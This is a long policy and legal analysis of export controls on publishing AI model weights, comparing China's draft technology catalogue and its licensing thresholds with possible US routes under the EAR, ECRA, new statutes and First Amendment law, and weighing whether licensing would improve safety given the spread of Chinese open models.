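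The public had until November 15 to comment. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an AI news site article, found no final catalogue or amended draft on the Commerce Ministry's pages on October 28. Until the ministries adopt a final version, the proposed license requirements have no legal force.

The same announcement also requires companies to register on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting anything listed in the annex. The requirement began immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies must determine for themselves whether their technology is listed. The requirement also covers exports already under way on October 16.

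An open-source license lets people abroad use the developer's technology, so publishing weights seems to fall under the licensing provision. But the form requires the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, and a developer can't really supply any of these when it posts a free file for the whole world. BIS created much the same problem for people who wanted to post files for making guns.

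Token Runner points out that registration is not a license. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and guard against risks. The duty to register covers everything in the annex, so the text appears to allow a company to register and then export a technology that the final catalogue will ban. In practice, registration would give officials a chance to intervene before the export.

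### Three tests for a restricted model

The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. Token Runner, which went through the annex item by item, gives the ones for large models. Item 266504X restricts a model that meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same figure as in the US diffusion rule
- it has at least two trillion parameters
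- its capability has reached a "globally leading level," which the annex defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The compute and size tests can give different answers for mixture-of-experts models, because all of their parameters count toward size but only the active ones count toward training compute. Take a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

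C ≈ 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model is well over the size threshold, so the draft would restrict it. The table adds two more hypothetical models.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Why the draft would restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Size |
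| 1.5 trillion | 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Compute |
| 400 billion | 30 billion | 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Ranking, but only if it is in the top ten |

The size test already covers some existing models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The test is easy to apply because anyone with the weights can count them, but size is a crude guide to danger. A developer planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could avoid the test by cutting it to 1.9 trillion, and would probably lose very little capability.

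The ranking test comes closest to measuring what a model can do, and it adjusts as the technology improves. A model that ranks eighth in spring may rank twentieth by autumn and no longer meet the test. In principle, a developer could avoid the test by waiting to export until competitors had overtaken its model.

A developer may not know its model's ranking at the time of export. CNAS noted that Kimi K3 reached the top of a well-known leaderboard for web-interface coding within a day of its launch, so the result came after the weights were out. A cautious developer could offer the model online first, let evaluators rank it, and then decide whether the weights needed a license. It would still need to know which evaluations count as "mainstream" and whether a top-ten place in one subject is enough to require one.

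Other items on the list could matter more to some open models because they ban exports instead of requiring a license. One prohibits exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes core data as key sensitive national data. Another item prohibits exports of technology for using AI to generate and vary malicious code. AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list instead.

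The ministries presumably had specialized hacking tools in mind, but a capable general-purpose model can also find software flaws, and may write malicious code once someone has removed its safeguards. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, its developer could not publish it, even if the open-source rules were lenient.

### Would a developer need permission to publish?

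The announcement excludes from the controls technology that has already entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or other means. On its own, this sounds much like the American exemption, but the Commerce Ministry's official question-and-answer, carried by the state broadcaster's news service 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), lists making AI technology open source among the exports that qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures."

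These statements suggest that a developer would need a license to publish a restricted model for the first time, but that the controls would no longer apply once the model was public. Token Runner interprets them the same way. If the exclusion for public material covered the first posting, the ministry would have had no reason to offer a simplified license for it. Developers could still publish models that meet none of the tests without a license, unless another item on the list applied.

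In World Trade Organization rules on import licensing, "automatic" means that officials approve every application, usually so that the government can keep track of trade. The Commerce Ministry seems to intend something similar for these exports. It says the process will "basically" achieve 即报即出, which means roughly that a company can export as soon as it files. But the word "basically" allows for exceptions, and the Q&A does not say how long approval may take, what a developer has to submit, or whether officials can ever refuse. Developers would therefore formally need permission, though they might always get it.

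The ministry was more definite about online access, saying that companies may use a restricted model to serve foreigners through a website, app or programming interface. This does not count as exporting the model, because the technology stays in China. Lutnick took nearly the opposite position in his June order to Anthropic.

The Q&A treats installing a restricted model on computers abroad as an export of technology. Installing a model requires its weights, although the Q&A never mentions them by name. A Chinese company that installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad can get an automatic license. The ministry excludes "lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices, even though these put weights on foreign phones and laptops. The ministry was probably thinking of small models built into products.

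Like the diffusion rule, the draft gives developers an incentive to publish weights, because publication would be easier to license than a private sale abroad. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to install a restricted model privately on a Brazilian bank's servers. It would need an ordinary license, unless some other simplified procedure applied. If it published the weights instead, the license would be automatic, and the bank could download and install the model itself. As with the diffusion rule, few companies would publish for this reason alone.

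### Why commentators disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from press coverage of the rules. Global Times reported that the controls did not cover technology already made public through open source, which could give the impression that open models were simply exempt. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) said the draft offered automatic licensing for open-source releases, which implies that those releases need a license. When DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed their registrations in October, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this "state approval," although the announcement requires only registration for now.

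People also disagreed about what the draft meant for the future. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that it signaled "a potential shift" away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, rejected the idea that China was simply restricting AI exports. The account said that the catalogue was meant to draw boundaries, and that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

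*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, cites a brokerage analyst who argued that the draft had made it clearer how companies can take general-purpose open models abroad. The founder of an AI start-up told the agency that smaller companies previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed, and were often too cautious as a result.

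The draft is mild compared with the options from July, as the optimists say. It does not bar a model from publication for being large or highly ranked. But it gives some support to Chilukuri's concern about where the policy could go. If the ministries dropped open source from the list of simplified cases, developers would need an ordinary license to publish any model that met one of the three tests. The ministries could make this change without writing a new definition or setting up a new licensing system.

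The draft does less for safety than its language about keeping AI under human control suggests. Automatically approving every application does not show officials whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. CNAS warned in July that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model which "clears a badly drawn line" spreads around the world. Automatic licensing would not solve that problem, although the government would learn which large models were about to become public. That information is useful only if officials are prepared to stop a release.

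### What Chinese developers have done since

Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered some of its models, according to Token Runner. 财联社 reported that the registration covers recent models and some that the company has not launched. MiniMax evidently thought it had to register open publication, or at least did not want to risk leaving it out.

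The state-affiliated account also said that AI companies could operate "as usual," as quoted in Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Two registrations in under a week suggest that the procedure is quick, at least for well-known companies that the government wants to see succeed abroad. They offer little evidence of how officials would treat a small developer or a model that alarmed them.

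Chinese companies also kept publishing software and model weights. DeepSeek made DeepInfer, its in-house software for running models, open source around October 20. The draft did not stop Z.ai, one of the companies in the July talks, from releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model worldwide. People could download them by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

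### The moment at which control ends

Neither US law nor the Chinese draft controls model weights that are already published. The US exemption also covers the act of posting them, while the Chinese draft would control that act as an export and exempt the weights only afterwards.

Suppose Larkspur in California and a developer in Hangzhou each want to post the weights of a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. Larkspur can do so without telling anyone. The Hangzhou developer has to register first, and would also need an automatic license if the draft became final. Once the weights are posted, a company in Toronto could copy either model without permission from either government.

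The 2000 US rule for encryption code, which let a publisher send its notice while posting the code, fell somewhere between the two. China's draft requires the developer to contact the government before anyone abroad has a copy, the only point at which a refusal could still keep the weights from spreading.

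## Legal routes from export control to licensing the publication of weights

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical California company, plans to post the weights of a frontier model on a Friday. The Monday before, the Commerce Department learns that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Under current US law, Larkspur can post the weights without asking or telling anyone. Commerce could try to require a license by amending § 734.7, sending Larkspur an is-informed letter, controlling the model as an emerging technology, or getting Congress to pass a new statute.

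The requirement would have to take effect before the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control at that point and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The law also limits what Commerce can do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) counted the EAR among the more promising existing powers, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly require new legislation.

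### A new paragraph in § 734.7

The publication exemption already has one paragraph that keeps published encryption software under the EAR and another that does the same for gun files. BIS could add one for weights. It would need to do three things:

1. State that weights described in a particular control-list entry remain subject to the EAR even when someone has published them.
2. Create that entry, since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026. Without an entry the weights would be EAR99, which companies can usually export without a license. The entry would have to require a license for nearly every country, because people almost anywhere can open a public website.
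3. Say expressly that posting the weights where foreigners can download them is an export, as its predecessor said of encryption code in 1996.

BIS can put a finished rule into force within days. It filed its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster. But agencies need much longer to write and agree on a rule, so Commerce would not have one in force by Larkspur's Friday unless it already had a text ready.

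The U.S. Code's *Administration of Export Controls* (2023) directs the President to rely, "as appropriate," on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence in running the controls. The President must also notify two congressional committees before amending the Export Administration Regulations, but the committees cannot veto the change. In practice, officials outside this group may make the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

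Larkspur could argue that posting is not an export, that ECRA does not cover weights, or that the First Amendment forbids the rule. Commerce would have the most difficulty answering the First Amendment argument. BIS's timetable for license applications is essentially the one that Judge Fletcher found inadequate in *Bernstein*. BIS could write a shorter deadline into the new rule, but it could not give developers the right to go to court, which ECRA denies them.

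### A letter before the files go up

Commerce could send Larkspur a letter on Monday afternoon. To do so, it would need to find an unacceptable risk under a provision such as § 744.22(b). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, has told Congress that the June letter to Anthropic did not need interagency review.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has usually used these letters to restrict exports to specific counterparties. Larkspur plans to give the weights to everybody, so it has no specific counterparty. Commerce would have to argue, as it might have in June, that only a worldwide requirement can keep the model from a few hostile agencies.

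The more serious difficulty is that a letter applies only to items subject to the EAR. Larkspur's weights are subject to the EAR on Monday, and Commerce could say that the license requirement covers whatever Larkspur does with them next. But BIS's guidance exempts technology that a transaction makes public, even if the control list would otherwise require a license. Publication would presumably also lift a requirement imposed by a letter.

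Commerce could rewrite that guidance quickly because it is on BIS's website, not in the regulations, but a court might not accept the new version. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, judges defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the agency did not adopt the reading just for the dispute. Section 734.7 expressly lists posting on a public website as a way of publishing. If Larkspur had relied on BIS's answer, it would also have a good defense to criminal charges, which require a willful violation.

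A letter might still work, because most companies would obey it. Commerce would also have a much better case against transfers made before the launch. Larkspur might want to send the weights to a foreign hosting company early so that downloads could start everywhere at once. A letter could block that transfer and delay the launch.

Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a part of the EAR, Larkspur could appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The letter would stay in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspended it. If the Commerce Secretary had signed the letter, as Howard Lutnick did in June, Larkspur would be asking the Secretary's subordinate to overrule him. Its First Amendment claim in court would be stronger than a claim against a general rule, because Commerce would have privately stopped one named publisher without a published standard.

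### Listing the model as an emerging technology

In June, Lutnick cited ECRA § 4817 without any apparent finding that the models were an emerging technology. Commerce could do better by going through the section's interagency process first. The departments involved must consider how foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. These factors make controls on open weights harder to justify, because foreign developers already publish strong models.

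The required public notice and comment would take months. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI, and Commerce might claim that this met the requirement. But BIS was asking how to identify emerging technologies and did not identify any. Under 50 U.S.C. §4817, Commerce must report the results of the process every 180 days to congressional committees and to the interagency committee that reviews foreign investment. If other countries do not adopt a control, the agencies can decide whether the United States should keep it alone.

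Commerce can list a new item faster through the 0Y521 entries. The Y stands for the product group, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. Commerce can list an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if Commerce wants to control it for foreign policy reasons. Exporters then need a license to export it to any country except Canada. The entry lasts for a year, and BIS can extend it.

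BIS used 0D521 for AI in January 2020, when it listed certain software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The control took effect on the day BIS published it. After the June order, Mayer Brown suggested the same category for frontier models.

Neither kind of listing would stop Larkspur from posting its weights, because both leave the publication exemption unchanged. But a listing would control Larkspur's private exports and could supply the entry that a new paragraph in § 734.7 needs. The findings behind a § 4817 control would also help the government show a court that the danger was real.

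### A new statute

Congress can legislate without consulting BIS or anyone else, but it is slow. The ENFORCE Act never reached a vote in the full House, and the Remote Access Security Act has stalled in the Senate. At this pace, Congress would pass a statute long after Larkspur's Friday, and probably after several more generations of models.

Congress could settle most doubts about legal authority by stating that the law covers weights, that posting them requires a license, and that § 734.7 does not apply. It could also regulate publication within the United States, which an export statute does not clearly allow. The ENFORCE Act is a poor model because it would have given Commerce broad powers without setting deadlines or providing for court review.

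Two later proposals set out procedures in more detail. One, which War on the Rocks published in July 2026, would create a review body and a narrow emergency power to restrict models. The government would have to prove its case in a written determination based on an independently validated finding. A restriction would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the decision.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would assign the safety reviews to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It also worries that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

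Larkspur could not argue that Commerce lacked authority under such a law, but it could still challenge the law under the First Amendment. Its chances would depend on how well Congress had written the safeguards.

### Whether posting for everyone is an export

Without a new statute, Commerce has to fit publication into ECRA's definition of an export. Besides deemed exports, the definition covers sending an item out of the United States "in any manner." When someone in Toronto downloads Larkspur's weights from a server in Virginia, the file leaves the United States. Larkspur could reply that it only made the file available and that the user in Toronto fetched it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading.

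Commerce would probably win this argument. In the gun-file case, Judge Jones thought "export" meant shipping goods abroad in the course of trade, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the words "in any manner" in ECRA. Anyone who posts a popular model on an open website also knows that foreigners will download it.

Larkspur would not be exporting the weights if it gave them to a US citizen in Ohio, so a license requirement under ECRA would leave it free to offer downloads to people it had verified as Americans or permanent residents, much as Defense Distributed screens its visitors. Anyone in Ohio who reposted the file openly would also need a license, although BIS would have trouble finding an anonymous uploader.

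Few developers of open models would want to check everyone's nationality, so in practice the rule would also keep many Americans from getting the weights. Larkspur could argue that Commerce was using an export law to build a domestic licensing system. This argument would rely on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The War on the Rocks proposal warns that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, only a clear statute will be enough. Commerce could answer that ECRA concerns national security, an area where judges usually defer more to the executive. But that deference would not guarantee that Commerce wins. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA, the sanctions statute, did not let the President impose tariffs, and three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

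### What the courts can still review

The Ninth Circuit held in the gun-file case that ECRA leaves the federal government immune from ordinary lawsuits over export controls. The ruling rests on § 4821 in the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure*, which also exempts Commerce from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement to take public comments on a rule. Before Congress passed ECRA in 2018, the 1979 export statute had a very similar exemption, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000).

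The Administrative Procedure Act separately exempts rulemaking that involves foreign affairs. In March 2025, the State Department tried to apply this exemption to trade in general. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said courts would decide how far the exemption extends. A former official expected little immediate change in export control, partly because ECRA already has its own exemption. Cremean (2025), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, predicts that courts will uphold agency decisions on exports.

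Constitutional claims almost certainly survive § 4821, which does not mention them. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing such claims. In *Karn*, Judge Richey refused to review whether the disk belonged on the munitions list but still decided the First Amendment claim. A plaintiff who seeks only an order to stop an official from violating the Constitution can also usually avoid sovereign immunity.

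Larkspur would find it harder to argue that Commerce had gone beyond its statute. The Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that when ordinary review is unavailable, such a claim succeeds only if the agency acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. Skipping the comment period in § 4817 might not be enough, because that section imposes a requirement, which is not quite a prohibition. Narrowing § 734.7 would not by itself break the law, because BIS, not Congress, created the exemption.

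Larkspur could also post the weights and defend itself afterwards. ECRA requires a hearing before Commerce imposes most civil penalties. In a 2010 case under the earlier export rules, the D.C. Circuit held that a company challenging Commerce's sanctions had to start in a federal district court. But a willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would take that risk to get a ruling.

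### The Berman Amendment

ECRA borrows one prohibition from IEEPA that might help Larkspur. The Berman Amendment, a 1988 law, keeps the President from using IEEPA to restrict exports of "information or informational materials." Congress later added that the format does not matter. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on TikTok, whose users exchange videos and other such material.

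The EAR lack the amendment's limit, as the Harvard Law Review post says, but ECRA, the statute behind them, has a similar one. Section 4813(b) generally bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA's exemptions protect, and § 4817 repeats the limit for emerging technologies. Legion LegalTech's argument that Fable 5 was informational material was therefore relevant even though Lutnick had relied on ECRA, not IEEPA.

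It is doubtful that weights qualify for the amendment's exemption. They are information in a broad sense, but the statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to. The Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, has read the amendment narrowly. For example, its Iran rules do not apply the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR.

The amendment also has an exception for material already controlled under two sections of the 1979 export statute. Congress repealed those sections in 2018, so Larkspur could argue that the exception ended with them, while Commerce could argue that it now refers to ECRA. If Commerce is right, the protection is nearly circular, because BIS could remove it by controlling the weights. Still, the exception helps Larkspur argue that technical data can count as information, because Congress would hardly have excluded export-controlled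 material if such data never could.

### Whether weights are speech

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

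An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Restrictions on them would then have to pass the strictest First Amendment test, although the essay concedes that the point is contestable. EFF, which challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argued in 2026 that freedom of expression requires access to tools like language models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that protections for code as speech create "genuine constitutional barriers." But the appeals courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code, so those cases do not establish such a barrier for weights.

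The "pure speech" argument depends partly on what a model produces. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues against treating a chatbot's answers as communication from one human to another. For example, a model can give an opinion about the best Beatle that nobody at the company that built it shares. The article does not claim that AI systems fall wholly outside the First Amendment.

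EFF's argument about users avoids this difficulty, because courts sometimes protect the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers. People write and do research with models, so requiring a license to publish weights would burden their speech too. Commerce could reply that its rule was aimed at hacking and that people could still use hosted models. A judge might well accept this, particularly if the rule covered only a few models.

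Commerce's explanation of the danger could affect how strictly a court reviews the rule. If Commerce cites a model's ability to break into networks by itself, it is regulating what the model does. But if the concern is that a model might teach someone to grow a pathogen, the harm comes from what a person reads, and the rule looks more like a restriction on content. The government can still win such a case, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court applied demanding review to a ban on giving terrorist groups training and advice, and upheld it. Even so, the rule would be easier to defend if Commerce based it on hacking.

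### Vagle's proposal

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that the government should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them, even before that question is settled.

In the case law on licensing speech, those protections are mainly clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review. With these protections, Larkspur might submit the model and its test results to Commerce, which would have 30 days to approve publication or find in writing that the model exceeds a published limit on dangerous capabilities. If Commerce missed the deadline, Larkspur could post the weights. If Commerce refused, it would have to go to court promptly and defend the finding.

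The government could object that it does not need all of these procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in a city park, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system did not need the strict procedures it had required for film censors. But the Court still required adequate standards and effective court review, and ordinary licensing under ECRA is weak on both. That supports Vagle's approach, because a license with no safeguards could fail even a fairly lenient test.

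The safeguards have drawbacks, since thirty days may be too short to test a frontier model properly and officials might have to explain classified evidence to a judge. But if a court later decided that weights were speech, it could strike down an entire licensing system that lacked safeguards. BIS could adopt the standards and deadlines by regulation, whereas full court review would need an act of Congress.

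### Ranking the routes by legal strength

No court has ruled on a license requirement for publishing weights, so this ranking is analysis and not settled law. It runs from strongest to weakest:

1. **A new statute with standards, deadlines and court review.** It would end most of the dispute about authority and could cover publication within the United States. Courts also give weight to Congress's judgment on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban, while assuming that the First Amendment applied. A law as bare as the ENFORCE Act would lose much of this advantage.
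2. **A new paragraph in § 734.7, with a matching control-list entry.** BIS did nearly the same for gun files, and ECRA makes the rule hard to attack on procedure. It would be in serious danger if a court held that weights are speech. Findings under § 4817 and a short deadline for decisions would make it easier to defend.
3. **A § 4817 control or a 0Y521 entry alone.** Either could be sound law for private exports, but the publication exemption would still let Larkspur post the weights.
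4. **An is-informed letter alone.** It has the same gap, and it also singles out one publisher without a public standard. It is the only one of the four that Commerce could realistically finish by Friday.

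## Whether licensing publication would achieve its aims

If the legal problems were solved and American developers needed a license to post the weights of a powerful model, officials would refuse it for models they thought too dangerous. The effect of a refusal on safety would depend largely on what other models people could download. In early December 2026, they could download a Chinese model that was about three months behind the best closed American model and ahead of every open American one.

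### The case for a license

Publication is the last point at which anyone can stop a model from spreading. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards with further training or carefully written prompts. In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

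Wrongly refusing a license is also easier to correct than wrongly granting one, because officials can approve a harmless model later but nobody can recall a dangerous one once it is published. Judge Davis reasoned similarly about the gun files.

Publication also gives everyone access to the same file. A developer can refuse to deal with a foreign army or a ransomware gang, but it cannot stop either from downloading weights posted on a public website.

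Supporters of a license can point to hacking in particular. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cited reports that someone had broken into several large South Korean banks that autumn using a Chinese hacking tool powered at least partly by a DeepSeek model.

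Five months is useful if software makers use the time to find and fix flaws in their products. A license is worthwhile if it keeps a capability from criminals until defenses improve, even if the capability later becomes public.

But Zhipu and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, and an American license would not have stopped either of them from publishing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights came out.

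| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 days |

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier.

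Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on how long a task a model can complete, and cites an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag.

These figures are all averages over many skills. Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at building websites but were well behind at expert professional work. In one test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap may be larger.

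Amazon posted Ergo's weights on December 1. If officials had refused permission, a hostile government could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, which had been available for nearly four weeks and scored higher on an overall index. The refusal would have achieved nothing as far as general ability goes. It could still have been worthwhile if Ergo had been unusually good at something specific that the index would not show, such as designing pathogens.

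Refusing a license would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish a model as good as Fable 5.2. Judging by the Chinese models in the table, a refusal might then delay the publication of any model that capable by two to four months. The benefit would be real but temporary, and officials would have to secure it again with each new generation of models.

This suggests limiting any license requirement to models that are better than the best public one, overall or at a particular dangerous task. BIS made a similar comparison in the diffusion rule to decide which closed models to control. Amazon could then have posted Ergo without a license unless the model was exceptionally good at a dangerous task. However, Chinese developers would in effect set the American threshold.

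### Who makes the open models

Chinese companies have quickly taken over this part of the industry. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture given at Harvard in October, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight models of each year. None of the four from 2023 was Chinese, but two of the four from 2024 were, as were five of the six from 2025 and all four from 2026. The list reflects one person's judgment and predates Ergo, but it shows a clear trend.

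Many developers already use Chinese open models. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers send requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts Chinese open models at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, up from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024.

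OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers, which has the opposite effect.

People also use open models for economically valuable work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for such work in early 2025, whereas Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

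### What American companies already use

The two House committees investigated three American users of Chinese open models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published the findings on November 20, 2026, and announced them in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

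IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

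Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. The absence of a fee makes the models attractive, but it also makes their use hard to measure because there are no sales to count. The committees chose companies they knew were using Chinese models, so the findings show how deeply a company can come to rely on them but not how many companies do.

Export controls can do little to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models, because they govern what leaves the country. When an engineer at DoorDash downloads weights from a Chinese developer, the file is coming in. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organizations. The listing restricts what people may send to Zhipu but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) expected the Trump administration to add more Chinese technology companies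 to the list. That could make it harder for them to get American technology, but would not by itself keep their weights out of the United States.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommended other tools. Their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and listing the models inside a product in an "AI bill of materials." They also want the United States to build open models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American developers offered no open alternative at the price and performance companies wanted.

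A broad license for publication would make that problem worse by adding cost and uncertainty for the few American companies trying to compete with Qwen and Kimi, without restricting either. Congress seemed to be moving in the other direction in September, when The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

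### An export rule with domestic effects

A developer that was denied an export license could still give its weights to verified Americans, but few developers would want to check every recipient's nationality. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

Refusing a license would in practice ban the open version of a model in the United States, but an American criminal could still use an older American model or a current Chinese one.

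Supporters of licensing could accept that it would also restrict Americans' access to models. If a model would help someone attack a power grid, it is hard to see why Americans should be able to download it anonymously. But the aim is then to regulate dangerous models whoever uses them, and export law is an awkward way to do that. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing to address the risks of all models, wherever they come from. A testing rule could at least reach American companies that build Chinese models into their products, though it would not reach a criminal with a private copy.

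Opponents of licensing also worry about influence abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free Chinese models with Huawei's cheap telecom equipment, because the developer gives away the weights, sells related products, and ends up with customers who depend on it. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

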